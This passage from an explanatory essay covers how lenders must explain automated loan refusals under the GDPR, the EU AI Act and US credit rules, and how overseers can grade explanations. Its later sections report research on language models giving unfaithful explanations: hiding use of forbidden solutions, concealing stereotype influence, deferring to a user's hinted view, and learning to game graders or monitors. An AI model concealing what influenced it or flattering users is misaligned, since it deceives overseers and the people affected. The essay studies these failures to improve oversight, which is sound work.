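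These rules let lenders simplify a great deal. A lender can name two or three factors without giving their weights, describing the calculation or saying what would have changed the result. But it can't replace a strange reason with a more plausible one. Under the official interpretations, for example, a lender that counts the age of the applicant's car must disclose that reason even if the applicant cannot see what the car has to do with repaying a loan.

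A lender also cannot tick the closest reason on a standard form if that reason is not the factor actually used. This seems to rule out translating a network's unfamiliar concept into the nearest human one, such as "irregular income", when the translation is wrong for the applicant.

The rules are this strict partly because of their purpose. Congress wanted applicants to be able to improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake. It also expected lenders to be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions. Giving applicants a plausible reason instead of the real one would defeat both aims.

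In the circular, the CFPB applied the rules to complex algorithms. It concluded that a lender may not use a model that leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand the model is no defence. It added that methods that explain a model after the fact only approximate it, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. In a second circular, the CFPB (2024) said that lenders using AI may not rely on the reasons in the agency's sample forms when those reasons are inaccurate.

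The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. Lenders still have to give specific reasons under the Act and Regulation B, but the agency's statement of how that duty applies to opaque models is no longer in effect. A court could still reach the circulars' conclusion from the requirement that reasons be accurate, but a lender can no longer be sure that the agency would insist on it.

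### Anna's letter under each law

The table compares four letters the lender could send, assuming in each case that the law applies. The entries are interpretations of the legal texts, not rulings.

| Letter | GDPR | Article 86 | US credit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your debt was too high." | Probably insufficient: omits her income and postcode | Probably insufficient: omits her postcode and the system's role | Probably insufficient: omits a principal reason |
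| "The reasons were your debt and your postcode." | Probably insufficient: omits her income and how the lender used the data | Probably insufficient: omits the system's role | Probably sufficient |
| The two-line formula, with no comment | Uncertain: it is short, but not in plain language | Probably insufficient: omits the system's role | Probably insufficient: does not identify the principal reasons |
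| "Our system made this decision from your income, debt and postcode. In your area you needed an income of 44 or a debt of 10. We would have approved you in an area we do not flag." | Probably sufficient | Probably sufficient | Probably sufficient |

The lender's best defence of the first letter would be under the US rules, where it might say that debt was the principal reason because it lowered Anna's score more than her postcode did. This seems weak, because there can be more than one principal reason and the lender would have approved her without the flag. The second letter avoids the problem, but it would not tell her that her postcode mattered only because her debt was above 10, which US lenders do not have to explain.

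The last letter is three sentences long, so the need to be concise is not a good reason to send the first. It also compares Anna with someone like Ben, which answers the question she would ask if she suspected unfair treatment. Whether the lender may use postcodes at all is a separate question under discrimination law, but Anna could hardly raise it without knowing that her postcode affected the decision.

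"Your debt was too high" did not deceive Dan, but it is probably still inadequate under the GDPR, because he is entitled to understand which of his data the lender used, including his postcode. Under the US rules, its adequacy depends on whether a factor that lowered his score without changing the decision can be a principal reason. The wording quoted in the circular does not settle this, so a cautious lender would mention the postcode to Dan as well.

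## Grading an explanation

A letter that meets the legal minimum can still be hard to use, or can answer a question Anna didn't ask. An overseer, such as an auditor or regulator, may also have to compare letters from many lenders or choose between two drafts. Overseers can grade a letter by testing its truth, omissions and usefulness, provided that a good result on one test doesn't make up for failing a more important one.

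### From the question to the grade

Suppose the lender has written "Your debt was too high", and Anna wants to know whether it treated her fairly. An overseer could proceed as follows:

- State the question and the foil. Anna is asking why the lender refused her if it approves other people with her income and debt.
- Test each claimed difference-maker by changing it. With a debt of 10 her score is 20 and the lender approves her, so her debt did make a difference.
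- List what the letter leaves out. The program also used her income and her postcode.
- Change the omitted factors and run the program again. With the flag cleared her score is 16, and the lender approves her.
- Check what readers conclude about other applicants with the same income and debt, and whether they change their minds on seeing the whole rule.
- Grade the letter on these results.

An overseer who stopped after changing the debt would have approved this letter. For a system with thousands of inputs, it makes sense to start by testing the omitted factors that the reader would most want to know about.

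Changing a factor in only one direction is a fairly weak test of an explanation. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used both directions to test explanations of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. An explainer compared two answers to the same prompt and named a behaviour that might have earned one of them the higher score. Another model then added this behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed both tests if adding the behaviour raised the score and removing it lowered the score.

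In one set of experiments, 32% of the explanations passed both tests at first. After the researchers trained the explainer on the test results, 48% passed, and predictions of which answer the reward model would prefer were right 92% of the time. So predictions can be very accurate even when more than half of the explanations given with them fail a direct test, although clumsy rewriting may have caused some of the failures. The equivalent tests for a claim about Anna's postcode would be to clear her flag, which gets her approved, and to add a flag to Ben's application, which gets him refused.

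### Which steps should be pass-or-fail

An explanation should be graded pass-or-fail on whether its causal claims are true and whether it avoids deceptive omissions. An omission is deceptive if readers would withdraw their conclusion on learning what was left out, and the explainer should have noticed the omission. Simplicity, scope and ease of use are matters of degree. A reader can reasonably accept a less complete explanation because it is shorter, but brevity doesn't compensate for a false reason. If anything, brevity makes a false reason more dangerous, because more people will understand and believe it.

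Jacovi and Goldberg advise against yes-or-no judgments of faithfulness. They are right about explanations of a whole system, but a letter about one decision contains a few definite claims, which the overseer can test separately. A more general claim can also pass if it specifies which cases it covers and is true of them.

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the overseer has to run each version repeatedly and decide in advance how large a difference counts. A claim that nobody has managed to test should get a third mark, "untested", because calling it true or false would be a guess.

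Ayonrinde and Jaburi also separate conditions an explanation must meet from qualities it can have more or less of. To be valid in mechanistic interpretability, an explanation must concern the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, give a step-by-step causal account and make predictions that could turn out false. They then compare valid explanations by their "explanatory virtues", the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

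These conditions would suit an engineer better than Anna. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a complete record of a network's calculation meets all of them, but they don't consider it a good explanation because it simplifies nothing. A correct statement of the factors that made a difference in Anna's case would not meet them all, because it leaves out the steps between those factors and the decision. None of the conditions deals with misleading omissions.

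### The explanatory virtues

The first virtue is accuracy, which is the probability that an explanation E gives to the data it has to explain:

Accuracy = P(x₁, …, xₙ | E)

Co-explanation measures how much better the explanation accounts for the data together than one item at a time:

Co-explanation = log P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) − [log P(x₁ | E) + … + log P(xₙ | E)]

Suppose the lender refuses both Anna and a neighbour with the same income and debt. One explanation is that the lender tosses a coin for each applicant, which gives the two refusals a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Another is that it either flags the whole street or doesn't, with equal probability. Each refusal still has a probability of 0.5, but the joint probability is now also 0.5, because the neighbours share a postcode. With logarithms to base 2, co-explanation is −2 − (−2) = 0 for the coin explanation and −1 − (−2) = 1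 for the street explanation.

Oddly, the formula gives the lender's full rule a co-explanation of 0, the same as the coin. The rule predicts every decision with certainty, so all the probabilities are 1 and all the logarithms are 0. A low score is therefore no reason to mark down an accurate explanation.

Two further measures concern ad hoc changes, which people make only to rescue an explanation from awkward evidence. One is the hard-to-vary score, which no small edit should be able to raise:

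Score = log(accuracy) − complexity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate the idea with a Greek myth in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter visits Hades. The myth makes a testable prediction, but someone could replace the characters without changing that prediction. It fails under the formula because a shorter story would predict the seasons equally well. An explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis does better because its predictions depend on every part of it.

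The other measure, which they adapt from the philosopher Samuel Schindler, applies to an added hypothesis H that accounts for the awkward evidence. H is ad hoc if the original explanation E and background knowledge B make it less likely than it would otherwise be:

Ad-hocness = P(H) − P(H | E, B)

Suppose someone claims that the lender's software requires income minus twice the debt to be at least 20, then learns that it approved Ben, whose figure was 16. They could add that a clerk made an exception for him. If such exceptions have a probability of 2% in general but only 0.1% where software decides, the ad-hocness is 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.019. They could instead add that the lender treats some postcodes differently. If what they know about lenders raises the probability of this from 10% to 30%, the ad-hocness is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20, so the addition is not ad hoc.

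The sign of this measure is more useful than its size. Ad-hocness cannot exceed P(H), so a very improbable excuse always gets a tiny score, even though overseers should distrust such additions most.

The other virtues include making narrow predictions, being consistent, appealing to general laws and predicting data that were not available when the explanation was written. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this last virtue fruitfulness and rank it among the three most important, along with simplicity and being hard to vary. One could measure simplicity by the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that would produce it.

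They say little about audiences. They note that researchers with different purposes can weigh the virtues differently, and suggest in an appendix that people should be able to look up one part of an explanation without reading all of it. But none of the virtues depends on what the reader asked, already knows or will conclude. This is reasonable for researchers choosing between theories of a network, but an overseer who used only these virtues would give a letter to Anna the same grade whatever she wanted to know.

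### The case for one overall score

Someone who has to sort thousands of letters, or decide quickly whether to rely on one, can't study a list of separate marks. There is some evidence that a single score helps. In *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), people who couldn't see a picture judged whether an AI system had correctly answered a question about it. The system's explanations often made wrong answers convincing. The researchers therefore scored each explanation on the share of its visual details that another model could confirm and on how strongly it supported the chosen answer over the alternatives.

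When participants saw the product of the two scores, their accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points, and they believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often. Describing the two qualities in words helped even more, so an overall score should probably come with a short statement of the reasons for it.

The researchers also compared ways of combining the scores. One system answered "noon" for a picture taken in the afternoon, and its explanation scored 0.50 and 0.57, which gives an average of 0.54 but a product of 0.29. Across three systems and three sets of questions, the product separated right answers from wrong ones best overall, while the average was closer to the actual chance of being right. The scores were meant to show whether to trust an answer, not whether the explanation is faithful, but for either purpose, multiplying keeps a high score from hiding a zero, as it can in an average.

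An overseer can combine the two kinds of criteria by scoring truth and the absence of deceptive omission as 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, then multiplying the total of the graded marks by both scores. A deceptive letter then scores 0, however readable it is.

### Three letters and two questions

The lender could send Anna any of these letters:

- the full two-line rule, with a note that her postcode is flagged
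- "Your income less twice your debt fell short of 20."
- "Your debt was too high."

Each explanation names something that made a difference, so all three pass the test of truth. The table grades them from 0 to 2 on simplicity, scope and ease of use. The grades are judgments, and another overseer might choose slightly different ones.

| Letter | "How can I get the loan?" | "Was I treated fairly?" |
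|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 3 (simplicity 0, scope 2, ease of use 1) | 2 (simplicity 0, scope 1, ease of use 1) |
| "Fell short of 20" | 4 (simplicity 1, scope 1, ease of use 2) | 0 (deceptive omission) |
| "Your debt was too high" | 2 (simplicity 2, scope 0, ease of use 0) | 0 (deceptive omission) |

If Anna wants the loan, the letter about falling short of 20 is the most useful. She can see that she has 40 − 24 = 16 and needs 4 more. An income of 42 with a debt of 11 would be enough, for example, since the lender approves everyone who reaches 20. The letter loses a mark for scope because its requirement is sometimes too strict. With a debt of 10, Anna would need an income of only 20, not the 30 implied by the letter.

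The full rule contains this information and more, but she has to work out what follows from it. "Your debt was too high" gives no amount, and the lender would refuse her again if she reduced her debt to 11. This explanation still passes the omission test if readers notice the amount is missing, but it should fail if most of them think any reduction would be enough.

If Anna wants to know whether the lender treated her fairly, only the full rule passes, because the other two letters don't reveal the flag. Even the full rule doesn't explain why the lender flags postcodes, and she has to make the comparison with an unflagged applicant herself. A letter saying "We would have approved you in an area we do not flag" would be easier to use.

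The letter with the best grade for one question gets 0 for the other, although the rule, Anna's details and the wording are the same. So an overseer should always publish the question with the grade.

The ranking of the letters that pass also depends on the weight given to each quality. If scope counted double, the full rule and the letter about 20 would tie at 5 on the loan question. Both short letters would fail the fairness question under any weights.

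### When grades become rewards

Developers often train language models by rewarding answers that score well. If they reward explanations the same way, the model learns to produce explanations that score higher, which may be more accurate or only more pleasing. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), uses the term "faithfulness bias" for reward models that score plausible explanations above faithful ones. A reward model that receives only text can't check an explanation against the process that produced the answer.

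*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) shows how this happens. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, maths problems and worked solutions that included the one it needed, and told it not to use them. The reward model gave high scores to correct answers that did not mention the solutions and lower scores to those that admitted using them. When the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that mentioned the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

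In a second task, the model chose a pronoun for a sentence about someone's occupation, with instructions to avoid stereotypes. Ferreira and colleagues counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the stereotyped answer, gave a different one when the researchers replaced the occupation with a neutral word, and did not mention the occupation's influence. Training on one reward model's preferences increased the share of unfaithful explanations from 13.7% to 20.8%, or from 14.1% to 25.0% when the researchers took the majority of 16 answers. With another reward model, the share fell slightly.

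They then gave the reward model the result of an intervention. If removing the occupation changed the answer, they added a sentence to the response saying that the occupation had influenced it, and the reward model scored the response with that sentence included. They did this whether or not the model had already admitted the influence, so it no longer gained by hiding it. After training with this change, the share of unfaithful explanations was 10.7%, or 7.5% by majority. In the maths task the same change made almost no difference, and a version that also used the correct answers helped only a little.

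### Training models to report what influenced them

Developers can also reward accurate disclosure directly. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word or someone's opinion into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. They rewarded the model for mentioning insertions that changed its answer and for leaving out those that did not. Half of the insertions changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned them would earn no more reward than one that never did.

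The researchers measured the correlation between an insertion's influence on a model's decision and its mention in the model's explanation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. It started near zero for the two small models they tested. After training, it rose to 0.664 and 0.607 for inserted opinions, and to 0.536 and 0.404 for inserted words. Some of this rise may not reflect better disclosure, because they measured each insertion's influence only once, before training, and the models' decisions could have shifted since. They also trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. Those models learned to detect the influence but still left it out of their explanations.

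Hase and Potts trained models by rewarding reasoning that helps a predictor, and also measured how often the models disclosed hints. On one set of logic problems, training raised the share of influential hints that a monitor could detect from the reasoning from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Instructions alone worked much less well. Even the best prompt, which described the test to the model, left a 25-point gap on their combined measure.

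In one of their examples, this training changed the model's stated reasoning but not its answer. A user asked whether it was wrong to have eaten their husband's last donut, and hinted that it was not. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning the hint. Afterwards, it reasoned that the act was wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same answer. The model still deferred to the user, but an overseer could now see this and try to correct it.

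Training can also teach a model to predict the effects of interventions on itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Qwen3-8B could predict exactly how removing a hint would affect its answer. The original model did so in 8.9% of cases, and a trained copy did so in 83.4%. A Llama model trained to make the same predictions about Qwen reached 58.1%, which suggests that a model has some advantage in describing itself. *Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage on different tasks.

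*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) reports a similar improvement when models stated how much weight they had given to different features of a choice, and some of the improvement carried over to other kinds of decision. Such self-reports could make explanations much easier to produce, but Li and colleagues warn that they need checking by more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high.

### The price of a readable explanation

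Developers may also reward an explanation for being easy to check. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained a model to solve school maths problems in a way that would convince a weaker model, the verifier. It solved 22.3% of the test problems, compared with 57.0% for a model trained only to be correct. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax".

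Kim and Lee avoided it by leaving the better solver unchanged and training a translator to rewrite its solutions for the verifier. This kept accuracy at 56.9%. The translator also had to argue for wrong answers as convincingly as it could, while the verifier learned to reject them. In the second round of training, the translator needed longer to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, so the verifier had become harder to fool.

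This design is promising, but the rewritten solution may not show how the solver reached its answer. The translator's final answers matched the solver's 99.8% of the time, which Kim and Lee call faithfulness, but a translator could match the solver's answer by inventing a new proof. A valid new proof may be all that anyone needs for a maths problem, but a new justification for a loan refusal would be one that the lender never used.

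Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some studies define legibility by whether a weak checker can reject bad answers, and others by whether a person can follow the reasoning. Reasoning can also read smoothly while omitting a step that only a stronger model could supply.

### Making grades harder to exploit

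Grading by intervention is the most important of the possible remedies because it rewards an explanation for matching something the overseer has measured. Its weakness is that a model can learn to disclose the influences the tests cover and keep hiding others.

The overseer should therefore keep some kinds of test out of training entirely, not just some examples of each kind. The models trained by Cheah and colleagues reached correlations of up to 0.691 on unfamiliar sets of questions, but the best correlation was only 0.178 when a model was trained on inserted words and tested on inserted opinions. Hase and Potts found that training improved their measure from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one.

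Rewarding admitted gaps addresses a different problem. Cheah and colleagues' models learned to write shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence, probably because saying less reduced the risk of a false claim. The reader of a short explanation can't tell whether nothing else mattered or the model left something out to be safe. Suppose a claim earns 1 point if it passes a test and loses 3 if it fails, while "I don't know whether this mattered" earns 0. Making a claim then raises the expected score only if the claim has more than a 75% chance of passing, since the expected score at 75% is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. A model could still avoid any penalty by always answering "I don't know", so an explanation that leaves the main question unanswered shouldn't pass.

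A second system can look for faults that the overseer didn't think of. If it earned a reward for every applicant a letter was misleading about, the reward would encourage it to try changing the postcode. Kim and Lee could train their verifier because each maths problem had a known answer. For explanations, the result of an intervention would have to replace that answer, so the second system must be able to run the first. Otherwise, the two systems would only be competing to persuade the overseer.

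### When no test is affordable

An overseer who can't test every explanation may be able to test a sample. If 60 letters chosen at random all pass, the overseer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the lender's letters would fail. This result describes the lender's letters as a whole, so Anna's letter may still be among the failures. It also stops being valid once the lender changes its system.

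Some checks require no access to the system. The overseer can compare a letter with the application, since an explanation that misstates Anna's income is wrong however the system reached its decision. This comparison would have caught the false complaints about missing facts in Rastogi's experiment with film profiles. A letter that passes should still be marked "untested", and neither fluent writing nor a high automatic score can replace testing. Joshi and colleagues point out that automatic scores for descriptions of a network's features can be high even when the features come from random structure.

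An explanation should include only claims that the evidence supports. A lender that has run no tests can tell Anna that its system received her income, debt and postcode, but not that the system refused her because of her debt.

Such a letter would not satisfy the US credit rules. If the lender can't afford to find the real reasons, the overseer should require it either to use a model whose reasons it can read or to have a person make a new decision on Anna's application and explain it.
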